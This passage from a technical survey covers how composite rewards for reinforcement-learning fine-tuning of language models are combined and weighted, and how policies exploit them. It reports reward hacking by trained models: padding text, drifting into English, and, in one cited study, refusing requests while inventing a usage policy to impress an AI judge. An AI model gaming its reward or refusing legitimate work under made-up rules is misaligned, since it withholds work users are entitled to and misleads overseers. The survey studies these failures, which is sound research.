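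They tested the method with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Common reward models look light-tailed, so they raised the rewards to powers of up to ten to make them heavy-tailed. Under the KL penalty, the score from a stronger held-out reward model did not rise consistently with the training reward. The two moved together more closely under higher-order Rényi penalties. The theory for KL itself is still incomplete. The guarantees in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) assume light-tailed noise and leave the heavy-tailed case open.

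### Runs that drop the penalty

The most direct evidence on gaming comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small judges to imitate a large one, then used the small judges for the reward and the large one for evaluation. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the training reward kept rising while the large judge's ratings eventually fell. The researchers compared KL penalty weights (β) of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with no penalty. Every policy gamed the judge in a similar way, so they left the penalty out of their other runs.

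When the judges reasoned before scoring, the policy learned a stranger exploit. It refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declared the refusal appropriate. The large judge rated these outputs highly. A starting model would rarely write such outputs, so a KL penalty might have had more effect here, but the reported comparison of β values is for the judges without reasoning.

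Other projects give less specific reasons for dropping the penalty. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sets β to zero because earlier work suggested that this improves performance. Gurgurov and colleagues did the same for their non-English reasoning models, following a variant of GRPO that omits the penalty. Their language and repetition terms therefore had to prevent the kinds of drift that a KL penalty would discourage. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the developers of the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models sometimes leave the penalty out too, and proposes a different form of regularization to counter reward gaming.

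Removing the penalty can also make training unstable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the only reward came at the end of the task, and its error grew during training. There was no separate starting model, and the penalty measured distance from the recent policy that had generated the training samples. Its purpose was to keep individual updates small, not to prevent reward hacking.

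### Penalizing unsupported text instead

Distance from the starting model is only a proxy for whether the scorer can be trusted on a given text. Some designs keep the distance but make closeness the main objective and treat the other terms as constraints. Others replace it with an anchor such as ordinary likelihood training on good answers. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to measure directly which texts the scorer is reliable on.

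The scorer outputs a reward and also predicts the next token as it would appear in the scorer's own training data. If a token has zero probability in that data given the preceding text, the method treats it as unsupported and assigns it the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep their normal values, so the policy can move far from the starting model without penalty, as long as it writes the kind of text the scorer has learned to score.

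The scorer was more reliable on supported outputs. In comparisons between policy outputs and the starting model's answers, it agreed with a stronger "gold" model on 75.9% of pairs when the policy output was supported and 58.1% when it was unsupported. During ordinary training, unsupported tokens became much more frequent as the gold model's ratings fell. With the new method, these tokens stayed rare, and the gold ratings kept rising at distances from the starting model where ratings for runs with a KL penalty had already begun to fall.

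This test was synthetic, with a gold model standing in for people, and Dai and colleagues leave rewards with several models to future work. The idea also fits trained scorers such as BLEURT or PrefBERT better than it fits BLEU and ROUGE. A trained scorer's training data could define its reliable range, but BLEU and ROUGE are formulas, and they score padded answers wrongly even when the English is familiar.

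## Should the terms be added, multiplied or used as gates?

Adding the terms lets a policy make up for failing one by scoring well on another. Multiplying them, or withholding all reward until certain checks pass, mostly prevents this, but then the policy learns nothing from a prompt on which every output fails. Products and gates tend to do better than sums in experiments, but the advantage nearly disappeared in a test that matched the strength of the terms. None of these comparisons used a similarity score.

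### Four rules applied to the same outputs

Suppose a program scores four outputs from 0 to 1 on similarity, length and format. A *weighted sum* adds the scores, here with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A *product* multiplies them, and a *minimum* keeps only the lowest. A *gate* sets the reward to zero if the output fails a condition and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The gate in this table applies to the weighted sum and requires a valid format and a similarity above 0.5.

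| Output | Similarity | Length | Format | Sum | Product | Gate | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest text | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Padded text | 0.80 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Good text, broken format | 0.78 | 1 | 0 | 0.668 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off-topic text, perfect format | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

The honest text ranks first under every rule. Under the sum, the off-topic text scores slightly higher than the good text with a broken format, because with these weights a valid format adds as much to the reward as 0.33 of similarity. The product and the minimum widen that gap. Ranking the off-topic text higher is reasonable if software can't read the output without the format, but not if a person could read it anyway.

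The padded text loses under the sum by only 0.02, and it would have won if padding had raised its similarity by 0.14 instead of 0.10. Under the product it would need a similarity of 1.17, which is impossible. The minimum penalizes this text more than the sum does, but it is more lenient about mild padding. An output with 0.75 for both similarity and length would score 0.75 under the minimum and beat the honest text, although it would lose under the sum, where it scores 0.80, and the product, where it scores 0.56. While similarity is the lowest score, the length score can fall without reducing the reward. A minimum also depends on comparable scales, since a term whose scores are usually low will nearly always determine the reward.

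GRPO turns the rewards in the table into these advantages:

| Output | Sum | Product | Gate | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest text | +1.14 | +1.15 | +1.02 | +0.98 |
| Padded text | +0.85 | +0.29 | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Good text, broken format | −1.01 | −1.60 | −1.00 | −1.63 |
| Off-topic text, perfect format | −0.98 | +0.17 | −1.00 | +0.05 |

Multiplying the terms or taking their minimum slightly reinforces the off-topic text, because the zero for the broken format pulls the group's average below that text's mediocre reward. The gate avoids this only because it also rejects text with low similarity, and it rewards the padded text almost as much as the honest text.

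*What Broke & Why* describes a weakness of adding terms together in a reward for a tool-using model. The reward added points for correctness and for grounding the answer in the tools' results, then subtracted penalties for cost, redundancy and the number of actions. This produced better behavior than rewarding correctness alone, but the model could earn the grounding points even when its answer was wrong, and it learned to exploit this.

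### Multiplying by a length factor

Subtracting a length penalty is especially risky with GRPO. If every output in a group gives a wrong answer, the rewards differ only in their length penalties. The normalization enlarges those differences however small the penalty's coefficient is, so the policy learns to give shorter wrong answers.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, therefore multiply. Their method, GR³, is:

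```
reward = R · 1 / (1 + α · length / average length in the group)
```

R is the task reward. If R is zero for every output, the whole reward is zero and length has no effect. With α = 0.33, the setting for mathematics and code, an output of average length keeps 75% of R, an output half that length keeps 86%, and an output twice that length keeps 60%.

Multiplication requires a task reward that is never negative, because a penalty factor of 0.5 would raise a reward of −1 to −0.5. Li, Lou and colleagues pass the reward model's score for chat through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1. The Catalan simplification reward sets negative values to zero before applying its length factor.

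The researchers choose the largest α at which an output with the group's top reward and average length almost never gets a negative advantage. This doesn't protect every correct output, because when all the outputs in a group are correct, they differ only in length, and the longest gets a negative advantage however small α is. The researchers drop groups in which every output has the top reward.

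The table compares ordinary GRPO with GR³. The mathematics and code results are for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the chat results are for an 8-billion-parameter model. Parentheses show average output length in tokens.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
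| LiveCodeBench (code) | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |

GR³ shortened the outputs considerably with little or no loss of quality. The chat results are the most relevant to composite rewards for writing, because ordinary GRPO doubled the length of chat answers. On a four-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO lowered the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9, while GR³ raised it to 44.1.

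Li, Lou and colleagues also tried subtracting the length term, with several coefficients. Each time, the outputs quickly became short and the task reward fell. In *DAPO*, however, a subtracted length penalty came with higher accuracy, probably because the penalty is zero for anything under 16,384 tokens, so a short wrong answer gains no reward from being even shorter.

The researchers then tested a hard gate in chat, which applied the length penalty only when R exceeded a threshold. Every threshold they tried did worse than ordinary GRPO, and the answers became shorter than the starting model's. Such a gate penalizes the length of an output just above the threshold but not of one just below it, so a slightly better answer can earn a lower reward.

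In chat, α was only 0.00133, so doubling the length of an average output reduced its reward by about 0.13%. It is surprising that such a small penalty could halve the length of the answers. The scores within a group may have become nearly equal as training went on, so that GRPO's normalization magnified the tiny differences due to length. The answers first grew and then shrank, which is consistent with this explanation.

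GR³ would only weakly discourage padding under a recall score. With α = 0.33, making an output of average length 10% longer lowers its length factor by about 2.4%, so the padding would increase the reward if it raised recall from 0.50 to just 0.513.

### Direct comparisons of sums and products

*SAIL-RL* (2025) trains a vision-language model to decide whether a question needs reasoning, to reason if it does, and to answer. The reward combines a score for each step. Multiplying the scores led to better benchmark results than averaging them: 49.4 compared with 46.1 on MathVision, 63.8 with 60.7 on LogicVista, and 66.1 with 63.8 on MMMU. But the average gave the answer only a third of the weight, so a wrong answer could still earn two-thirds of the maximum reward. A sum with more weight on the answer might have narrowed the gap.

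*Self-Harmony* (2025) makes a better-controlled comparison by setting the sum's weights to match each term's influence in the product. Both versions reached similar accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, and the product's only advantage was slightly faster learning early on. This suggests that part of the product's advantage in other comparisons comes from poorly chosen weights in the sum.

### When every output fails

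Multiplying three pass/fail checks, or using all three as gates, gives an output zero reward unless it passes every check. If every output in a group gets zero, the policy learns nothing from that group. When an output has an independent 50% chance of passing each check, it passes all three 12.5% of the time, and a group of eight outputs has a 34% chance of getting all zeros. If the chance per check is 20%, the chance of an all-zero group rises to 94%. Adding the checks would still give an output that passed two of them a higher reward than one that passed none.

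One remedy is to teach the model the basics first. AWS's guide *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* recommends supervised fine-tuning first if the rewards are consistently zero. *FACES* (2026), a paper on emotional support conversations, begins with a reward that adds scores for format and response quality. Its main reward then averages three scores for understanding the user's situation and multiplies their average by scores for the chosen strategy and the response. The paper avoids multiplying all five scores because that would make training too sensitive to noise. If five scores are all 0.8 and one drops to 0.6 by chance, their product falls by 25% but their average falls by only 5%.

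Another remedy is to keep the factors above zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) grades the steps of a model's reasoning and multiplies the reward by one factor for each of four kinds of bad step:

```
factor = 1 − λ · (share of steps of this kind)      with λ < 1
```

With λ = 0.5, even an output made up entirely of one kind of bad step keeps half its reward. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes document pages, uses a length factor of at least 0.3 for short outputs. The developers subtract a penalty from the reward for long outputs but not for short ones, because a subtracted penalty could make an empty page score higher than half a page. That is plausible if other terms penalize errors in the half page, since an empty page has none.

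A third option is to gate only the checks that the application cannot do without. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) does this:

```
reward = language · format · (0.5 · task + 0.5 · auxiliary)
```

The format score is 0 or 1, and the language score lies between 0 and 1. The auxiliary score averages three measures: signs of step-by-step reasoning, the length of the response and the length of the reasoning. The other terms can't make up for the wrong language or format, but a wrong answer can still earn up to 0.5 from the sum inside the brackets for its length and reasoning phrases. The format gate also rejects a reasoning block that contains only a placeholder such as "none" or "no reasoning", so the designers evidently thought that checking for non-empty text was not enough.

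### The minimum of three checks

*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes chat models that play characters in a game. After supervised fine-tuning, the models sometimes wrote overly long replies, broke the formatting rules or repeated themselves. The reinforcement learning reward is the minimum of three scores, each 0 or 1:

- Format is 1 if the reply marks actions and speech correctly.
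- Length is 1 if the reply has between 1 and 100 characters outside the action descriptions.
- Diversity is 1 if no sentence is too similar to one from the character's earlier replies. The program compares the sets of adjacent character pairs in two sentences and allows an overlap of up to 40%.

Because every score is 0 or 1, the minimum equals the product. The all-fail problem was probably mild here, since the fine-tuned models made these mistakes only some of the time, so a group would usually contain some replies that passed.

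The next table shows the effect on the 8B model when it played characters from the game's own world, averaged over five runs.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 77.3 | 100.0 |
| Diversity | 88.1 | 98.0 |
| Language quality | 97.6 | 98.8 |
| Consistency with the character | 90.9 | 90.6 |
| Memory of earlier facts | 75.0 | 68.8 |

The first two measures use almost the same rules as the reward, so they mostly confirm that the policy learned to pass the checks. The other three are closer to held-out measures. Of these, language quality and character consistency hardly changed. The memory score fell, but it varied by about 14 points between runs after training, and it rose on the smaller 4B model.

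None of the three terms measures the quality of a reply. A dull or irrelevant reply of 30 characters earns the full reward, so the quality had to come from the earlier fine-tuning. The length rule also does not count action descriptions, so the policy could make them long without penalty. Its perfect score on the benchmark's length measure, which appears to count the whole reply, suggests that it did not do this much.

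### A threshold on similarity

*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, the project on Tibetan, gives no credit for embedding similarity s at or below a threshold τ and rescales the rest:

```
similarity reward = 0                   if s ≤ τ
similarity reward = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)   if s > τ

reward = 1.5 · similarity reward + 1.0 · language check
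```

The threshold matches the minimally adequate level the model reached after brief supervised fine-tuning. It should keep the policy from learning from chance differences between poor outputs.

Rescaling also magnifies differences in similarity above the threshold, doubling them if τ is 0.5. With the original weights, the off-topic text from the four example outputs now scores 0.40, which correctly places it well below the good text in a broken format (0.536). But the padded text now scores 0.68 and ranks above the honest text (0.64), so the designer would also need to increase the weight on length.

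The language check gives 1 for an output in one language and 0 for a mixed one. The paper calls this check a hard constraint, but its formula adds the check to the rest of the reward. With τ = 0.5, a mixed output with a similarity of 0.9 would earn 1.2, more than the 1.0 for an off-topic output in pure Tibetan. Multiplying by the check instead would enforce the constraint, because any mixed output would earn 0.

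Reinforcement learning raised similarity from 0.56 to 0.72 in translation and from 0.58 to 0.64 in headline writing. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which were not in the reward, also rose. Supervised fine-tuning on all the data did better in translation, reaching a similarity of 0.83, and GPT-5.2 rated its translations better in 59.2% of comparisons, against 33.5% for reinforcement learning. For headlines, GPT-5.2 rated the reinforcement learning model better, by 51.2% to 35.1%. After translation training, the reinforcement learning model also kept more of its Chinese reading ability than the fine-tuned model, scoring 47.0 against 41.8 on a standard test.

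The researchers compared several rewards on translation. Without the language check, training with a reward that combined BLEU and embedding similarity ended at a similarity of 0.23, far below its starting value. With the check, similarity reached 0.62. Adding a length term did not improve the translations and lowered the Chinese reading score by about two points. The researchers did not test removing the threshold or multiplying by the language check, so the effect of either choice is unknown.

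### A penalty that adjusts to the group

In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues combine a quality score for creative writing with checks on constraints such as word limits. The quality score comes from a reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons. To check the constraints, a language model turns the prompt into a checklist, and an output passes only if it satisfies every item.

A fixed penalty can be too small. If most of a group breaks the constraints, a well-written violator may still score above the average and be reinforced. Liao, Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate the penalty separately for each group, making it just large enough to put every violator below the average:

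```
penalty = (n · v + n · γ − total) / (n − k)
```

Here n is the number of outputs, k is the number that violate a constraint, v is the highest quality score among the violators, *total* is the sum of all the quality scores, and γ is the minimum distance below the average that a violator's score must fall. Suppose three outputs score 8, 8 and 3, the second breaks a constraint, and γ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4, which lowers the second output's score to 4. The new average is 5, so only the first output gets a positive advantage.

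Unlike a gate, this rule preserves differences in quality among outputs that violate a constraint. The second output still ranks above the third, which obeys the constraints but is badly written. If every output in a group violates a constraint, n − k is zero and no penalty can put them all below their own average, so the researchers discard the group.

The method was compared with simpler rewards on Qwen2.5-32B, using three benchmarks. WritingBench measures writing quality, and the other two measure how well a model follows instructions.

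| Reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.14 | 74.8 | 83.4 |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 68.4 | 80.4 |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9 | 84.0 |
| Adjusted penalty, less filtering of groups | 7.34 | 77.8 | 87.1 |
| Adjusted penalty, full method | 7.93 | 79.0 | 86.7 |

Training on any single reward made the model worse at what that reward did not measure. Averaging the rewards avoided most of this damage, and the adjusted penalty did better than averaging on all three benchmarks. Much of the gain in writing quality came from a separate change, filtering out uninformative groups. The adjusted penalty also beat averaging on three other models, except that a small Llama model scored slightly lower on ComplexBench (52.4 against 53.9).

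In a human evaluation on 200 prompts, the full method won 33.5% of comparisons with averaging and 45.5% of comparisons with the quality-only reward. The rest were ties or losses. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure.

### What commercial services offer

Some fine-tuning services let customers combine these terms without writing a training program. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a "multigrader" that can join a text-similarity score, such as BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR, to an exact string check. The customer writes the formula, which can use addition, multiplication and minimums. OpenAI's example averages a tolerant match on a person's name and an exact match on an email address, so an output with the right name but the wrong email can still earn half the maximum score. OpenAI also recommends scores that change gradually over pass/fail ones, which helps with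 the all-fail problem. OpenAI is closing the service, and according to its *Deprecations* page, remaining customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027.

Customers of Amazon's service decide in their own code how to combine the terms. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, that code can combine several criteria but must return one overall score. AWS provides a template for format checks and also advises customers to check for reasonable length.

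Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a multigrader much like OpenAI's. Its example averages two scores: the output's BLEU score against a reference summary and a check that the output matches a label. The example is meant to show the syntax and would make a poor reward. Both graders score the whole output, and the check requires it to equal the label exactly, so a policy could get about half the maximum by writing only the label. Multiplying the scores would remove that shortcut, but a perfect summary would then score zero because it isn't identical to the label. A better fix is to ask for the summary and the label in separate fields and grade each separately.

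## How are the weights set, and why do the written weights mislead?

Designers usually choose the weights by hand, or try a few values and keep the best. These weights can mislead because a term's influence also depends on how much its score varies among the outputs in a group. A term with a small weight and widely varying scores can outweigh one with a large weight and nearly equal scores. Scaling every term to the same spread corrects this, and in one experiment it kept translation models from drifting into the wrong language. But the scaling also magnifies noise, and it can reward padding under weights that would otherwise discourage it.

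### Weights chosen by hand or by a small search

Gurgurov and colleagues trained their non-English reasoning models with the same four weights, from 1.0 for correctness down to 0.1 for format, across both base models and all four languages. They write that they did not tune the weights exhaustively, and they report no run with other values. They suggest that Spanish and French, where both models ended below their original accuracy, may need separate weights.

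Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, calculate most of the weighting. Their reward has a topic term, which compares key phrases from the summary with key phrases from the source documents, and a length term. The weights come from this formula:

```
weight = (factor / σ) / (sum of factor / σ over all terms)
```

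Here σ is the standard deviation of the term's score, measured on about 5% of the training data. The factor is 2 for topic and 1 for length. The researchers chose 2 based on performance on a development set, but they don't report scores for other values in the main text.

Suppose the topic score has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the length score 0.20. The formula then gives weights of 0.89 and 0.11. Anyone who saw only the weights would conclude that topic matters eight times as much as length, although the designers wanted it to matter only twice as much.

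Two other projects published small searches over weights. *DECOMPOSER* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to turn a MIDI file, which lists the notes of a piece of music, into a short program that plays it. One term of the reward measures how closely the program's notes match the original, and the other measures how readable the code is. With no weight on readability, the programs matched well but were close to note-by-note transcriptions. Larger weights made the code more readable and the music less accurate. The researchers chose 0.5 for readability and 1.0 for accuracy, because higher readability weights reduced accuracy much more. A musician who wanted an exact copy could reasonably choose a lower readability weight.

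In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) train models to describe images. Precision is the share of a caption's claims that are true and refer to something a person could point to in the image. Recall is the share of the reference caption's claims that the new caption covers. A language model also rates the quality of the writing. The researchers varied the weight on precision and kept the weights on recall and writing quality at 0.3.

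| Benchmark | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapArena (preferred in comparisons) | −13.8 | −3.8 | −5.8 | −12.0 | −10.0 |
| DCScore (correct and complete) | 41.2 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| CaptionQA (useful for answering questions) | 73.6 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 75.3 |

Including precision at all mattered far more than its exact weight. The researchers chose 0.1, which gave the best CapArena score. They also report their main results on these three benchmarks, so the search may have inflated those results slightly.

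### A break-even rule

A designer can check a set of weights against a known exploit before training. If Δ is the change that the exploit causes in each term's score, then under a weighted sum:

```
the exploit raises the reward if  Σ weight · Δ > 0
```

If padding raises the similarity score by 0.10 and lowers the length score by 0.40, it increases the total reward whenever the length weight is less than a quarter of the similarity weight.

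| Similarity weight | Length weight | Gain from similarity | Loss from length | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.080 | −0.020 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.060 | +0.010 |

The two sets of weights look similar, and a designer might move from the first to the second just to put more emphasis on content. With the second set, the padded text would score higher than the honest one among the four example outputs used earlier to compare sums, products and gates. The margin is only 0.01, but GRPO's normalization can magnify it.

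To find the Δ values, a designer can pad some honest outputs by several different amounts and score the original and padded versions. If a few extra words raise similarity by 0.04 and lower the length score by 0.05, light padding raises the total reward whenever the length weight is below 80% of the similarity weight. Inside a tolerance band, where the length score doesn't change, no length weight can offset the gain in similarity.

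The rule covers only exploits the designer has thought of and measured. Weights that prevent padding can still reward a keyword list of the right length, or text in the wrong language.

### How spread changes a term's influence

The break-even rule compares two versions of one output. How much a term shapes the whole update is a separate matter, and Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure it by the correlation between the term's score and the advantage. They prove that for very large groups under ordinary GRPO:

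```
correlation of term i with the advantage = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ)
```

σᵢ is the term's standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and Xᵢ is the sum of the term's covariances with the other terms. In a real group of eight or so, the correlation varies from group to group around this value. The written weight enters by multiplying the term's scores, so σᵢ here means the weight times the standard deviation of the raw score.

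If the terms are independent, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ. For two terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ is √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Squaring these gives each term's share of the advantage's variance, 0.04 and 0.96. This share is one way to express a term's *effective weight*, while its *nominal weight* is the coefficient in the formula. Two terms with equal nominal weights can therefore have effective weights of 4% and 96%.

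Similarity scores are especially likely to lose influence this way because they often differ little within a group. With the same weights of 0.7 and 0.15, if similarity has a standard deviation of 0.05 and length has one of 0.30, the weighted standard deviations are 0.035 and 0.045. If the two are independent, length accounts for 62% of the variance in the advantage, although its written weight is less than a quarter of similarity's.

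*CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example of a reward with several terms, one of which accounts for about 91% of the total variance. This imbalance comes from adding scores with different spreads. The paper also notes that GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not change the terms' relative weights, because it scales the whole group's update.

The imbalance gets worse when the terms conflict. Suppose the terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have a correlation of −0.3. By the theorem, the smaller term's correlation with the advantage is −0.10, so on average the update favors outputs that score worse on that term, even though its weight is positive. Similarity and length scores conflict like this whenever longer outputs match more of the reference.

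A term can have a large spread without being informative. Ichihara and colleagues ran a simulation in which a small network chose among 50 options and received three scores for its choice. All three depended on the same underlying value, but their added noise had standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. Ordinary GRPO improved the two more precise scores slowly or not at all, because the noisiest score dominated the advantage.

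### Separate normalization in translation

The method that Ichihara and colleagues propose, MO-GRPO, normalizes each term before adding:

```
advantage = Σ (score on term k − group mean of term k) / (group standard deviation of term k)
```

If the two terms are independent, each now has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original spreads. If they have a correlation of −0.3 with each other, each has a correlation of 0.59 with the advantage, so neither gets worse.

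The main test was translation from English into Japanese. The reward combined BLEURT, the trained similarity scorer, with a readability score that falls when a text uses difficult Japanese words. The researchers trained three models of about three billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then compared each model's translations with those it produced before training, on both accuracy and readability.

| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate against untrained model |
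|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

Under ordinary GRPO, Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example, it answered with an English paraphrase of the English source, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. The MO-GRPO model's Japanese translation scored 0.40 and 0.69. By the break-even rule, the English answer gets the higher reward unless BLEURT has almost five times the weight of readability.

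MO-GRPO prevented the drift into English, and its BLEURT score for Sarashina (0.69) was nearly as high as in a run that trained on BLEURT alone (0.70). The win rates are harder to interpret, because MO-GRPO barely changed either training score for Qwen, yet GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations 88.8% of the time. Something that neither term measures must have changed, but there was no human evaluation to show what.

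The researchers also tested translation into Chinese, with a different readability score. After GRPO training, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for other languages cut the GRPO figure to 1.2% and raised GRPO's win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO with the same penalty reached 74.0%. Separate normalization mainly helped where the designer had not anticipated the exploit.

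Another comparison normalized each term with a fixed mean and standard deviation, measured in advance on an older set of translations. This did almost as well as normalizing within each group, and it also prevented the exploit. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a reasonable scale for each term is what matters. This supports Li, Xu and colleagues' approach of dividing by standard deviations measured beforehand.

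### When different groups get the same advantages

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different problem with adding the terms first. Suppose a group has two outputs, and each output's reward is the number of checks it passes, out of two. The table uses the sample standard deviation, as the paper does.

| Checks passed by the two outputs | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages with separate normalization |
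|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GRPO treats all three groups alike. Separate normalization gives the second group a stronger update, which is sensible because one of its outputs is better on both checks.

With equal weights, separate normalization gives the same total score to three outputs that each pass exactly one of the two checks, although the paper claims it would tell them apart. Each output that passes one check fails the other, so its two normalized scores are opposites and add up to zero.

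GDPO normalizes each score separately, as MO-GRPO does, multiplies the results by weights, and adds them. It then normalizes the sums across the whole training batch so that adding more terms does not make the updates larger. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

In the first experiment, models learned to call software tools. The reward had a correctness term that ranged from −3 to 3 and a format term that was 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. The gains on a three-billion-parameter model were smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for formatting.

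GRPO without the division by the standard deviation learned correctness about as well as GDPO but ended with 0% correct formatting. A likely reason is that when the outputs in a group are equally correct and differ only in format, the division turns those small differences into full-size advantages. Without it, such groups contribute little compared with groups in which correctness varies by several points.

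The second experiment rewarded models for correct answers to mathematics problems and for staying within 4,000 tokens. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, all three models did better with GDPO than with GRPO, but they stayed below their original accuracy. The researchers then changed the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it. The table shows the results for a seven-billion-parameter model.

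| Training | Who earns the length reward | AIME accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | correct short answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | correct short answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Lowering the weight on the original length reward from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 had almost no effect. For GRPO, the share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by less than half a percentage point. Only at a weight of 0.25 did the model follow the limit clearly less closely. Liu, Dong and colleagues explain that a model can learn to be brief much more easily than to be correct.

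The break-even rule gives a more specific explanation, at least for GRPO. At a weight of 0.5, exceeding the limit loses 0.5 in reward, so it raises the expected reward only if the extra reasoning increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems allow so large a gain. Halving the weight to 0.25 lowers the requirement to 25 points. When only correct answers earn the length reward, a policy that is right 10% of the time within the limit loses much less by exceeding it. Even at a weight of 1.0, longer reasoning raises this policy's expected reward once its chance of a correct answer exceeds 20%. This would explain why changing the condition had more effect than halving the weight.

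### Continuous scores and equal sums

Similarity scores rarely tie exactly, so the table of passed checks does not describe them well. Ye and colleagues extend the argument to continuous scores. If the other outputs in a group stay fixed, the remaining output's advantage depends only on its weighted sum, because that sum also determines the group's mean and standard deviation. With equal weights, a caption that scores 0.9 for precision, 0.3 for recall and 0.6 for writing therefore receives the same advantage as one that scores 0.6 on all three.

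It is debatable whether this is a flaw. A designer who adds scores with fixed weights has chosen the rate at which one quality can make up for another, and GRPO preserves that rate. Normalizing each score separately makes the rate depend on how much each score varies in the group.

Separate normalization made a large difference in practice. With equal weights and separate normalization, the three-billion-parameter captioning model scored 52.0 on DCScore and −12.0 on CapArena. Without separate normalization it scored 38.0 and −71.8, well below the untrained model's 43.3 and −34.0.

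Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss of fine distinctions between scores, but differences in the scores' spread could explain it equally well. Their writing score drops to zero when a caption is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference, and such jumps could easily outweigh small differences in precision and recall. A run of ordinary GRPO with each score divided by a fixed standard deviation would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper does not report one.

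### Checks that every output passes

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a format check has no influence when all eight outputs in a group pass it, whether its weight is 0.2 or 20. It matters only in groups where some outputs pass and others fail. Suppose format has a weight of 0.2 and similarity a weight of 0.6. If one of the eight outputs breaks the format and the similarity scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the weighted standard deviation is 0.066 for format and 0.030 for similarity. Format then accounts for 83% of the variance in the advantage, provided the failure is unrelated to similarity.

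This behavior is mostly useful in a safeguard, since the check matters when something goes wrong. But a check offers no protection against an exploit that passes it. Once a policy always produces valid tags, the format term cannot discourage padding inside them, however large its share of the written weights.

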